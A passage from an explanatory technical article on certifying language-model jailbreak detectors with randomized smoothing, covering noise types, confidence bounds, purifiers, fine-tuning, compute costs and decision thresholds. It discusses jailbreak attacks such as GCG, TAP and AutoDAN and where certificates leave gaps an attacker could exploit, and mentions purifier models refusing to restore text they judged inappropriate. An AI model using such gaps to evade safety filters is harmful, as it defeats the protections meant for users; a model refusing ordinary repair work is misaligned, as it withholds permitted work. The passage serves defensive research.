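where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. All copies in a group have the ratio (s/(1 − β))^(j−i). The designer sorts the groups by that ratio and fills them from the bottom as before. For d = 1 there are three groups, the three rows of the earlier table.

For the same β, τ and p_A, substitution noise never gives a smaller radius than masking noise, provided that the substitution noise is at least as likely to keep a token as to turn it into any particular other one. This is because anyone can turn a masked copy into a substituted copy, without knowing the original message, by filling the gaps with random tokens and sometimes overwriting a visible one. So whatever a model can do with substituted copies, some model can also do with masked ones, and the worst case for masking must be at least as bad.

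In the eleven-word language, masking with β = 0.5 guarantees a vote share of only 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47 after one replacement, while substitution guarantees 0.70. Most of substitution's advantage comes from the chance that the noise turns *secret* into *purple*. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens this almost never happens, and the guarantee for substitution falls to 0.47001.

With real vocabularies, the formulas give nearly the same guarantee for both kinds of noise at the same p_A, so the choice depends on which one gives the higher p_A. A mask shows the detector that a word is missing, whereas a random word can mislead it.

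Substitution noise can turn any message into any other of the same length. If the detector votes "harmful" on every possible copy of one message, it therefore votes "harmful" on all messages of that length, and the certified radius is unlimited. Under masking noise, even a p_A of 1 guarantees no more than β^d. This difference matters little in practice, because no finite number of test runs can establish that p_A is exactly 1.

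### Keeping a fixed number of tokens

The designer can keep exactly k of the n positions, chosen at random, and hide the rest, instead of hiding each position independently. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed this method in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* for images in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount.

The argument is the one for masking, with a different count. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the positions to keep, and C(n − d, k) of them avoid all d changed positions. When the choice avoids them, the two copies are identical. So the vote share of any class can rise or fall by at most

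Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).

A majority verdict is safe if p_A − Δ is above 0.5. Under the margin condition, the top class must lead its rival by more than 2Δ, because the attack may shift Δ of the vote from one to the other. The two conditions are the same when there are only two classes. With more classes, the margin condition can certify a winner that has less than half the votes, but the designer has to estimate the vote shares of all classes at once, which makes each estimate less precise.

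If the noise keeps two of the sauce message's eight words, there are 28 possible copies. One replaced word affects 7 of them, so Δ = 0.25. Two affect 13, so Δ = 0.46, and three affect 18, so Δ = 0.64. A detector with p_A = 0.99 or more would be certified for two replacements, but p_A can only be that high if the detector calls all 28 copies harmful, including one that contains only *in the*.

This is much more reasonable for long inputs. Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, and their smoothed classifier still got about 97% right. With 45 pixels kept, changing eight pixels gives Δ = 0.38, so any image with a vote share above 0.88 is safe against such a change. More than half the test images met that threshold. When Levine and Feizi kept only five pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%.

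*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies the same count to jailbreaks. Its method separates a prompt into structural and semantic tokens and samples k of the semantic ones, so n in the formula is the number of semantic tokens and d is the number of those the attacker changes. As with pixels, a small k makes it more likely that a copy contains none of the attacker's tokens, but it gives the model less information.

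### Estimating the vote share

Every formula so far uses p_A, which nobody can compute exactly except in toy cases, because there are too many possible copies. The designer instead draws N copies at random, runs the base model on each and counts the harmful votes, K. The observed share K/N could exceed p_A by chance, and a certificate based on it could then be false.

The usual remedy is the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence bound for a proportion. Choose an acceptable error probability α, such as 0.01. The lower bound is the value p at which the chance of getting K or more harmful votes out of N is exactly α:

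Σ C(N, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(N−i) = α, summed from i = K to N.

If the true vote share were below this value, a count as high as K would occur with probability less than α. The designer then uses the bound in place of p_A. Chen and colleagues prove that this is safe, since a lower clean vote share never leads to a higher guaranteed share after the attack.

When all N copies agree, the equation reduces to p^N = α, and the bound is α^(1/N). Showing that p_A is at least 0.99 with 99% confidence then requires 0.99^N ≤ 0.01, or at least 459 copies. If one copy differs, the same guarantee requires 662.

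How much additional copies help depends on the threshold. With masking at β = 0.9 and a majority vote, 145 unanimous copies certify six tokens, and no number of copies can certify a seventh because 0.9⁷ is less than one half. With β = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.001, 459 unanimous copies certify six tokens and 100,000 certify nine. Gaussian noise is similar to the low-threshold case. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence needs on the order of 100,000 copies, even if the classifier never makes a mistake.

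Choosing the winning class and estimating its vote share from the same copies would bias the estimate upwards, so they use 100 copies to guess the class and a fresh set of 100,000 to estimate its share. A detector doesn't need this step when the only verdict to certify is "harmful", because the designer has fixed the class in advance.

The certificate applies to the exact average g, but a deployed system must also estimate g for each incoming message, normally from far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when the vote is too close, and returns the wrong class with probability at most α. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the exact verdict, but may push the vote close enough to the threshold that the system often abstains. A safety filter can block the message whenever this happens, which protects the filter but causes some extra refusals.

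These runs take a lot of compute, and researchers are still trying to reduce their number. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote share of an image in a single run, then subtracts a safety margin measured on a separate calibration set of images. This replaces up to 10,000 runs per image, but the error probability is now an average over images from the same source as the calibration set, which an attacker's image need not resemble. With Clopper–Pearson sampling, the confidence level applies to each input separately, wherever the input came from.

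### What the base model has to satisfy

Cohen and colleagues' proof holds for any function f, deterministic or random, even if f gives similar inputs different outputs. It could be a huge language model behind an interface that only returns answers. The proof also doesn't depend on how f was trained, which is why people hope certification needs no retraining. But an ordinary model may not have a useful p_A on noisy input, and Cohen and colleagues did train their classifiers on noisy images.

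The only firm requirement is that f must be a fixed function of the noisy copy, because the masking proof relied on identical copies getting identical treatment. That fails if the base model can also read the original message, perhaps through a conversation history without noise added, or if its answer to one copy depends on its answers to earlier ones. The model can sample its answers at random as long as the randomness is independent for each input, as Lee and colleagues specify, and f(z) is then the probability of a harmful vote. The model also has to stay the same, because if a provider updates it after the designer has measured p_A, that measurement describes a different function.

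The proof applies only to the smoothed model. The base model's classification may still change when an attacker replaces one word. A developer who computes certificates but then deploys the base model alone to save money has no guarantee.

What can be certified also depends on which message the developer measures. In a test, the developer knows the original harmful prompt and can certify that it stays flagged after d replacements. In use, the system receives a message that someone may already have altered. The masking argument works in both directions, so the vote share of any original within d replacements is at most 1 − β^d higher than that of the received message. If adding 1 − β^d to the received message's vote share still leaves it below τ, no original within d replacements would have been flagged. With β = 0.9 and τ = 0.05, no message can be certified "safe" in this way, because a single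 replacement may change the vote share by 0.1, though the low threshold does allow "harmful" to be certified against more replacements.

Separate certificates for different parts of an input do not combine in general, as Delattre and colleagues prove. Imagine a filter for posts that pair a picture with a caption, where changing either one alone could lower a vote share from 0.95 to 0.55. Each certificate holds at a threshold of 0.5, but an attacker who changes both the picture and the caption may push the share well below it. Delattre and colleagues solve this by adding substitution-type noise to the text and Gaussian noise to the image, multiplying the text and image ratios for each noisy copy, and ranking all copies by the product. This matters most for posts whose picture and caption are harmless separately but harmful together.

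### From generated text to a yes or no

Voting requires a short list of options, but a language model produces free text. If every distinct answer counted as its own class, two noisy copies of an input would rarely produce the same one. Researchers therefore certify a yes/no property of the system, and Chen and colleagues describe three such properties.

The simplest is the verdict of a detector that reads the prompt, as in the examples above. The certificate then guarantees only that the detector keeps flagging the prompt. It does not cover what the language model would write if the detector let the prompt through.

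Smoothing can also certify the first token of the answer. Many optimized jailbreaks work by making the model begin with "sure", so f(z) can be the probability that it does not. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 1 − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. The most probable token must have a probability of at least 1/V, so if "sure" is less probable than that, it can't be the model's top choice. But for a vocabulary of 50,000 the threshold is 0.99998, and the masking formula can't certify even one replaced token unless β is at least that large, which means masking almost the whole prompt. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that aim for a different opening.

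The most ambitious option is to have the model answer each noisy copy and a judge label the answers safe or unsafe. Then g(x) is the probability of a safe answer, and a certificate at threshold τ guarantees that an answer to a random copy is safe with probability at least τ. A majority threshold would allow nearly half the answers to be unsafe. A developer who wants 99% has to set τ = 0.99, and by the masking formula β must then also be at least 0.99. A detector doesn't need such a high threshold because it only has to turn the votes into one verdict, so a bare majority, or much less, is enough. Chen and colleagues therefore certify detectors in their experiments, and say that practical certificates for judged output may remain difficult.

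Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, also put a judge after the model, which in their case answers questions about images. They add Gaussian noise to the image but not the text prompt, so their certificates cover only changes to the image. Besides the labels harmful and harmless, they consider a robot's fixed list of commands, such as opening or closing a gripper, and groups of answers that a judge model labels as equivalent in meaning. They point out that in the harmful/harmless version, the smoothed system returns a label instead of an answer.

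Seferis and colleagues correct for the judge's mistakes. If the judge mislabels a fraction ε of answers and the lower bound on the observed vote share is q, they use (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) as the lower bound on the true share. They also show that when q is above one half, q itself is a valid bound for any ε below one half, so the developer doesn't need to know the error rate. Both results assume the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. A judge that passes 30% of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake would label 58% of answers harmless when only 40% are, so a certificate for "harmless" would be based on a false majority. Treating the judge as part of f avoids the assumption, but the certificate then applies only to the judge's verdict.

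## Does certification avoid retraining, and what does it cost instead?

The smoothing proof holds for any base model, so certifying a model doesn't require retraining it. But if the model wasn't trained on masked or scrambled text, its p_A may be too low for the certificate to be useful. If the noise hides 60% of tokens, replacing one token can lower the vote share by up to 0.4, so a majority certificate for one token needs a p_A of at least 0.9. A detector that recognizes the sauce message in only 85% of its copies gets a radius of zero, so the proof is still valid but covers only the original message.

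Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that an unmodified model can do better. They turned GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not publish, into a detector using only a written instruction. With substitution noise, it reached an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens over 50 harmful requests. Llama-3-8B, prompted in the same way, reached 1.54. Useful certificates are therefore possible without retraining, though these depended on a separate model that repaired the noisy text and on an extremely low decision threshold.

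### Repairing the noisy copy

Researchers first met this problem with images. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, and this became standard practice. Park and colleagues did the same in 2026 for all four classifiers they tested.

To avoid retraining an existing classifier, Salman and colleagues (2020) trained a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise from each image before the classifier receives it. For the denoiser, Carlini and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, so they did not have to train that either.

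The proof still applies because the denoiser receives only the noisy copy. The denoiser and classifier together count as f, and p_A is the pair's vote share.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports certified accuracy for both approaches on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly and certifies at a given distance. At an ℓ₂ distance of 0.5, the classifier that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noise reached 47.6%, and an unmodified classifier behind a diffusion model reached 51.6%. The second classifier has a different architecture and got five times as many copies per image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining. Still, the figures show no sign that leaving the classifier unmodified lowers certified accuracy.

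Someone had to train the diffusion model, but they trained it to generate images, and any developer can now put it in front of any classifier for similar images.

### Text with missing words

The counterpart for text is to train a model on sentences with missing words. RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, hides a fixed share of the words in each copy of the input and takes a vote among the model's predictions. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that RanMASK's developers fine-tuned the base model for this task, meaning they trained the existing model further on examples of it.

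Fine-tuned models can stay accurate when much of the text is missing. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News, a dataset of news items sorted into four topics, was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden. The median certified radius rose from one word to five. (The radii for masking rates of 70% and below are larger than the strict counting formula allows, which is a fault in the certificate, not the training.) But news topics are an easy test, because an item about football usually contains several words that reveal its topic, whereas whether a short request is harmful may depend on one or two.

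Changing the noise level can also mean retraining. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, a 2023 paper on a competing defence, compares its method with RanMASK at a masking rate of 30% instead of 90%. The researchers retrained RanMASK at the new rate so that the noise would be the same in training and in use.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid training altogether, so their method, self-denoising, has the language model repair its own input. The method hides some of the words, gives the model a few worked examples of filling gaps, and asks it to complete the sentence. The same model then classifies the completed sentence. If so many words are missing that the model could only guess, the method deletes the gaps and the model classifies what is left.

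They tested self-denoising on Alpaca, a small open model, without changing its weights. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, accuracy on unattacked sentences was 84% with masking alone and 90% with self-denoising. On AG News, it rose from 82% to 84%. When an attacker could replace up to 5% of the words, self-denoising improved certified accuracy by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These are probably relative gains, not percentage points, since the paper's other improvements are relative.

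The baseline in these comparisons was RanMASK without its developers' fine-tuning, so the results show that filling in the hidden words helps a model that hasn't had this fine-tuning. They don't show that it helps as much as fine-tuning would. Comparing Alpaca's 82% with the fine-tuned RanMASK's 91.1% can't settle this, because the base models differ and Alpaca scored only 85% on AG News even with no words hidden.

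*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) extends the method to jailbreaks, including attacks aimed directly at the smoothed model. With self-denoising, the share of attacks that failed kept rising as the noise increased, unlike with two smoothing methods without a denoising step. This test result is not a certificate, but it fits the idea that denoising lets a model tolerate more noise.

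### Which models can do the repairs

The purifier repairs each copy before the detector reads it. Chen and colleagues usually used a text diffusion model that Lou and colleagues had already trained to restore scrambled text. They then tried ordinary language models instead. The table gives the average certified radius, in tokens, for a Llama-3-8B detector with each purifier.

| Purifier | Masking noise | Substitution noise |
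|---|---|---|
| Text-diffusion model | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.76 | 1.42 |
| Llama-3 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 0 |

The two small models failed because they did not follow the instructions. Vicuna often repeated its system prompt, and Llama-3 sometimes answered "(no output)". Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the prompt and concluded that small models may need fine-tuning. The prompt for GPT-4o also needed several revisions. With early versions, models refused to restore text they classed as inappropriate, or altered words that the noise had left intact.

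Substitution noise was harder for GPT-4o because nothing marks the replaced words. The model changed too many words and often turned harmful ones into harmless ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that this version of the task also needs fine-tuning.

The diffusion model can make the same kind of mistake. In one request for help to "hack into" a company's network, it changed "hack" to "log". This protects the system if a language model answers the repaired text, but if a detector reads it, the harmful request looks safe and p_A goes down.

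GPT-4o's radius of 2.76 with masking noise has the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an average of 2.12 tokens per request could change before it might stop being harmful, so the certificate covers some messages that are no longer harmful. A strong purifier can cause this by guessing the missing word from context. Given *Tell me the ___ ingredient in the sauce*, it may well fill in *secret* even if the customer wrote *main*, and the detector then flags a harmless question.

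### The case for fine-tuning

In February 2026, Cheng, Yang and colleagues argued the opposite in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They say that ordinary language models learn from complete text, so their answers become erratic when they have to infer a request from, say, half its tokens. If this lowers p_A to about 0.5, the certified radius is zero. They call training on sparse text "a prerequisite for certified safety".

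They first tried to make the noise less disruptive by blocking the model's attention to the hidden tokens. The model then computes its answer as if those tokens were absent, while the others keep their positions. Deleting the hidden tokens would change those positions, and replacing them with a special mask symbol disrupts a model that wasn't trained with one. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be done through an ordinary API.

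They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts with known safety labels, including 80% of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. In each training step they hid a random share of the tokens and trained the model to give the correct safety label, or a refusal, from the rest. They went through the data three times using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. This training is modest, but it changes how the base model behaves.

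The table compares the original model with the fine-tuned and smoothed one. The first three rows give attack success rates. GCG optimizes a suffix using the model's gradients, TAP is a black-box attack, and AutoDAN evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned and smoothed, 70% of tokens kept | Fine-tuned and smoothed, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 84.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
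| TAP | 68.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| AutoDAN | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy on harmless questions | 96.5% | 94.1% | 86.5% |

These are large improvements, but Cheng and colleagues both fine-tuned Llama-3 and smoothed it. They did not report a run with the same smoothing but no fine-tuning, or one with fine-tuning but no smoothing. Their ablation study varies only the share of tokens that the model keeps. The drop from 84.2% to 1.2% could therefore come from the smoothing, from learning to read sparse text, or from practice at refusing harmful requests.

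The closest comparison without the training is their self-denoising baseline, which let 18.9% of GCG attacks through. That method also differs in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training either.

The paper's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. For the setting that keeps 70% of tokens, accuracy on harmless questions is 94.1% in the main results but 67.9% in the ablation study, although the paper describes both as scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The certified radii are in dispute because the theorem states a weaker condition than the one its proof derives. The paper gives a plausible reason for fine-tuning but does not test it experimentally.

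Much of the apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues comes from how much noise each group used. Chen and colleagues altered only 10% of the tokens for their main certificates, so the detector received nearly the whole request. The diffusion model also repaired the copies, and the lower bound on p_A averaged about 0.95 without any fine-tuning.

A changed token remains visible in 90% of the copies, however, so a majority vote cannot certify anything. Chen and colleagues had to set the decision threshold at 0.000046, so the smoothed model flags a message if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. With a threshold of 0.1, their average radius falls to zero. A developer who wants a majority vote has to hide more than half the tokens, and the argument for fine-tuning is much stronger in that range.

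A threshold as low as 0.000046 is usable only if the detector almost never flags noisy copies of harmless messages. Chen and colleagues chose it by running the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in an ordinary set. If the detector flags none of the copies, the prompt's true rate of false alarms is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. To keep false alarms rare, they instructed the detector to label unclear requests as safe. They warn that they used the same prompts to choose the threshold, so the result is not an independent estimate of false alarms on other traffic.

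### Guarantees built into the network

Some methods prove robustness without noise or voting, but they usually need special training to give useful bounds. Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each number in the input, wide enough to include every permitted change. It then computes the range of possible values after each layer of the network. The certificate holds if the right answer's lowest possible score is above every other answer's highest. In an ordinary network, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until the answers' score ranges overlap and the method can't prove robustness. Developers therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow.

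Another approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, L. If the input moves by a distance r, each output score can change by at most L × r. A classifier whose top score leads by a margin m therefore keeps its answer for any r below m/(2L). But the constants of successive layers multiply, so thirty layers that can each double a distance give a bound on L of about a billion, which makes the certified radius negligible. To prevent this, developers constrain the layers during training.

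Both methods require the network's weights and, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note, often need adapting for new kinds of layer. Text is also difficult because replacing one word can change the model's input substantially. Zhang and colleagues described this sort of verification as very challenging for large language models, so they chose smoothing.

The best results that Zargarbashi and colleagues cite for such methods are for image classifiers. LipNeXt-2B, which has about two billion weights judging by its name, reaches a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a distance of 0.14. The smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained with noise reaches 56.1% at the same distance, but it needs 2,000 runs per image to do so, while LipNeXt needs one.

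### How many runs a certificate takes

Smoothing without retraining moves computation from training to use, because the base model has to read every copy. Suppose a developer has enough compute for ten copies of each message and the detector flags all ten. The formula α^(1/N) gives a lower bound of only 0.63 on p_A, at 99% confidence. Certifying one replaced token by majority under the masking formula requires 0.63 − (1 − β) ≥ 0.5, so the noise has to hide about 87% of the tokens.

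At that rate, about a third of the copies of the sauce message are blank. A detector that classifies blank messages as safe therefore has at most about a 2% chance of flagging all ten copies.

Using more copies lowers the masking rate needed for certification. The table gives the lowest rate that can certify robustness to one or two replaced tokens by majority vote when the detector flags every copy.

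| Copies | p_A is at least | Masking needed for one token | Masking needed for two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 87% | 93% |
| 30 | 0.86 | 64% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.955 | 55% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 50.5% | 71% |

Using more than a few hundred copies gains little, because even a p_A of exactly 1 would require 50% masking for one token and 71% for two.

At Chen and colleagues' settings for masking noise, where the threshold is far lower, certifying robustness to two changed tokens takes about 460 unanimous copies, three takes about 4,800, and four takes about 85,000. Five can't be certified with any number of copies, because the noise hides all five changed tokens in only one copy in 100,000, which is below the threshold.

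Chen and colleagues drew a million copies of each prompt. Their full set of certificates took roughly two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors, or about 2,700 processor-hours, although each configuration covered only 50 short prompts. They could have avoided most of this computation, because the average radii did not change when they recalculated the results as if they had drawn 100,000 copies. With 10,000 copies, the average radius for masking noise fell from 1.64 tokens to 1.39.

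Certifying images also takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues calculate that Cohen and colleagues' procedure takes about 110 seconds per image, or over 1,500 processor-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. Self-denoising adds computation because the language model runs twice on each copy, first to fill the gaps and then to classify the result. Cheng and colleagues save some computation by processing the fixed part of the prompt once and reusing the result for every copy.

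A set of test prompts only has to be certified once, but a low threshold also means the filter needs a lot of computation in daily use. If an attacker pushes a message's vote share down to just above 0.000046, the exact smoothed model still flags the message, as the certificate guarantees. A deployed filter, however, needs roughly 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of drawing even one harmful copy, which takes about 11 minutes at 100 runs per second. A filter that draws only a few hundred copies would nearly always miss the message.

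### Attempts to reduce the number of runs

The simplest way to save is to draw fewer copies and accept a smaller radius. Seferis and colleagues worked out how much this loses for Gaussian noise on images. With n copies, the average radius is about

1 − 1.64 · z/√n

times what unlimited copies would give, where z depends on the permitted error probability. At their error probability of 0.1%, z is 3.29. The formula then gives 46% of the full radius for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The derivation assumes that nearly all inputs have a vote share above 0.7.

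Seferis and colleagues tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images, using harmful prompts paired with images that an attacker might alter. With 100 copies, they obtained about half the radius they got with 10,000, close to the prediction, and lost about 15% of the certified accuracy. On four graphics processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000. With up to about 50 copies, it took no longer than a single answer, because the processors could handle them all at once. They point out that a busy service may not have this spare capacity, since it already processes different users' queries together.

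This saving shrinks the radius but leaves the guarantee's confidence level unchanged. It also needs no training, since the experiments used LLaVA unmodified. It is harder to apply to text, because a token radius changes in whole steps, while a Gaussian radius shrinks smoothly as the bound on p_A falls. When the average radius is only one or two tokens, a slightly lower bound may leave the radius unchanged or may cut it in half.

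Park and colleagues' surrogate, which predicts an image's vote share in one run, saves much more computation but requires training. They copy the base classifier and train only its final part. On four image datasets, their certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of full sampling. The surrogate learns from examples made by sampling the training images in the ordinary way, so the method starts to save computation only after about 50,000 to 100,000 queries, or about 180,000 to 210,000 when compared with sampling methods that stop early on easy images. A developer who replaces the base model or changes the noise level has to repeat the sampling and training.

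The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because in their main comparison Park and colleagues allow a 25% chance that the calculated bound on an image's vote share is too high. They allow the sampling methods the same error rate, so the comparison is fair, but Chen and colleagues allow only 1% and Seferis and colleagues only 0.1%. Park and colleagues also report results for stricter settings, down to 1%.

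In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed proxy certificates, which keep the original classifier but relax the guarantee. Before deployment, the developer runs the full, slow certificate on a few hundred typical inputs and then chooses a quick test, such as whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds some level. The level has to be high enough that the test rarely passes inputs that failed the full certificate, with a margin for what an attacker could do within the radius. After that, each new input needs only the quick test.

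On ImageNet at a distance of 0.14, the proxy certified 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing. It took 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, 50 of them to choose the label. The gap grows with distance. At 0.5, the proxy certified 29.0% of images and ordinary smoothing 54.7%. A developer can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At 0.14, this certified 72.4% of images, slightly more than ordinary smoothing because the method allows some false approvals, but it still took 829 runs per image.

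Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried the method on text, with a certificate that covers inserted tokens. For one insertion, the full certificate covered 89.3% of AG News items and the proxy covered 70.7%. For three, they covered 61.8% and 23.9%. This experiment is not evidence for certification without retraining, because the base model, a small language model called RoBERTa, was fine-tuned on AG News with the matching noise in every training step.

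The test needs less computation than the full certificate because its guarantee is only marginal: like the surrogate's, it holds on average over inputs from the same source as the developer's sample. In these experiments, the test may approve up to 5% of inputs even though an attack within the radius has changed the classifier's answer. That is reasonable for auditing a dataset or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate, two of the uses Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest. But someone trying to jailbreak a model also chooses the original request, and can keep looking for one on which the test fails.

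## What happens when the base model is unstable under noise?

A base model is unstable under noise if it labels some noisy copies of a harmful message harmful and others safe. This disagreement lowers the clean vote share, p_A, which reduces the certified radius. The certificate is still valid because the smoothing proof doesn't require the base model to be consistent.

If masking noise hides 90% of tokens and the detector decides by majority vote, a p_A of 0.99 gives a certified radius of six tokens, 0.8 gives three, and 0.6 gives none. At 0.6, a single replacement could lower the vote share to exactly 0.5, which isn't a majority. All three certificates are correct, but the last covers only the original message. Provided the model handles each noisy copy independently, its erratic answers lead to a false certificate only if the developer overestimates p_A, and the Clopper–Pearson bound limits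 the chance of that.

Instability reduces the certified radius more for text than for images. Under Gaussian noise and a majority vote, an image classifier with a p_A of 0.6 still has a radius of 0.25σ, whereas the token radius has already dropped to zero.

Hiding more tokens increases the possible radius but also lowers p_A, so more noise doesn't solve the problem. The table shows both effects for the Llama-3-8B detector that Chen and colleagues tested on 50 harmful requests. The second column gives the radius that the masking formula would produce if the detector flagged every one of a million copies. The other two columns give the average radii they measured.

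| Share of tokens altered | Radius of a perfect detector (masking) | Measured, masking | Measured, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| 25% | 7 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 14 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 75% | 34 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 93 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The largest values in the second column exceed the length of a one-sentence request, so no detector could reach them on this set. Still, the measured radius falls when noise rises from 10% to 25%, even though the possible radius nearly doubles.

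Fine-tuning the model on noisy input or repairing each noisy copy can raise p_A. But in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note that smoothing is less useful as an add-on for a finished model if it requires such fine-tuning.

### The certified radii

For their main certificates, Chen and colleagues used 10% noise, the text-diffusion purifier and a million copies of each request. They also certified a version that replaces random characters instead of tokens, as SmoothLLM does. The table gives the average radii.

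| Noise | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (radius in tokens) | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Substitution (radius in tokens) | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Substitution (radius in characters) | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

GPT-4o is much stronger than Llama-2-7B, but its radius is larger by less than 0.2 tokens. At this noise level, certifying one replaced token requires a p_A of about 0.90, two require 0.99, three require 0.999 and four require 0.99995. For each further token, the detector must miss at most a tenth as many copies, so even a large improvement in the detector may not add a token.

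The 99% confidence level applies to each request separately. Across 50 requests, the chance that at least one estimate of p_A is too high could be up to 39%. That matters little for an average, but someone who relies on all 50 certificates at once would need a higher confidence level for each.

Chen and colleagues got much larger radii for attacks at the end of a request. They left the first ten tokens untouched, appended 20 repetitions of a padding string, and applied noise to everything after the tenth token, since a defender can't know where an attacker's suffix begins. With 25% noise, the Llama-3-8B detector's average radius was 6.41 tokens under substitution and 6.57 under masking. These radii count replaced tokens in the padded region. They don't give the length of a suffix that an attacker may append or cover changes to the first ten tokens.

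The difference comes from those ten tokens, which hold much of a short request and stay unmasked in every copy, so more noise does help in this setting. The average radius rises to 12.35 at 50% masking and is infinite at 100%, because the noise erases everything after the tenth token. At that level, if the detector flags the first ten tokens, no suffix can change the verdict, even a benign one such as "do not answer this". The infinite average is also uninformative, since one infinite radius among the 50 would produce it.

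### One harmful vote in 22,000

All these radii depend on the decision threshold of 0.000046, at which about one harmful vote in 22,000 copies is enough to flag a message. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius for other thresholds at 10% noise, across 150 request-detector pairs, using Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o as detectors. The second column again assumes a perfect detector.

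| Decision threshold (τ) | Largest possible radius (masking) | Average, masking | Average, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 4 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the bottom rows come from a limit of the proof, not from instability. At this noise level, the proof can't guarantee a vote share above 0.1 for any detector, however good.

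The upper rows also show how the radii are distributed. At a threshold of 0.01 the radius can't exceed one, so an average of 0.89 under masking means 89% of the pairs got a certificate for one token. Each row above that allows one more token and adds about 0.25 to the average, so about a quarter of the pairs reached a radius of four. The typical certificate covers one replaced token, and a minority with almost unanimous votes raises the average to 1.64.

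A developer might therefore prefer the threshold of 0.01. Most requests would keep their one-token certificate, while an ordinary message would need over 200 times as many harmful votes to cause a false alarm. The filter would also need far less computation. If an attack pushes a message's vote share down to the threshold, about 300 copies give a 95% chance of drawing a harmful vote, compared with 65,000 at the lower threshold.

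The evidence on false alarms is limited. Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on MTBench, a set of ordinary questions for comparing chatbots, and the confidence level again applies to each question separately. They used a prompted detector because Llama 3 Guard, an existing safety classifier, raised more false alarms in their tests. But few ordinary questions resemble harmful ones, and a threshold this low is most likely to cause false alarms on harmless messages that do.

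Suppose a customer writes *Tell me the main ingredient in the sauce*, and masking noise hides *main* in 10% of the copies. If the purifier fills the gap with *secret* in one of every 2,000 of those copies, one copy in 20,000 contains the forbidden request, and the filter blocks the customer's innocent question.

A certificate can even guarantee this false alarm. If the message with *secret* has a certified radius of one, the smoothed model must also flag the message with *main*, because the two differ by one token. The same is true of every harmless message within the certified radius of a harmful one, so a larger radius is desirable only until it includes edits that change the meaning of the message.

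### How few words decide a request

Chen and colleagues call this point the Human Bound. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information someone must remove to make a request harmless. Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't count, since the information survives. If an edit must remove both a harmful action and its target, K is 2. A judge who always reads correctly would change the verdict after some set of K edits, so that judge's radius is at most K − 1. In the sauce message, *secret* alone may determine the verdict, in which case the right radius is zero.

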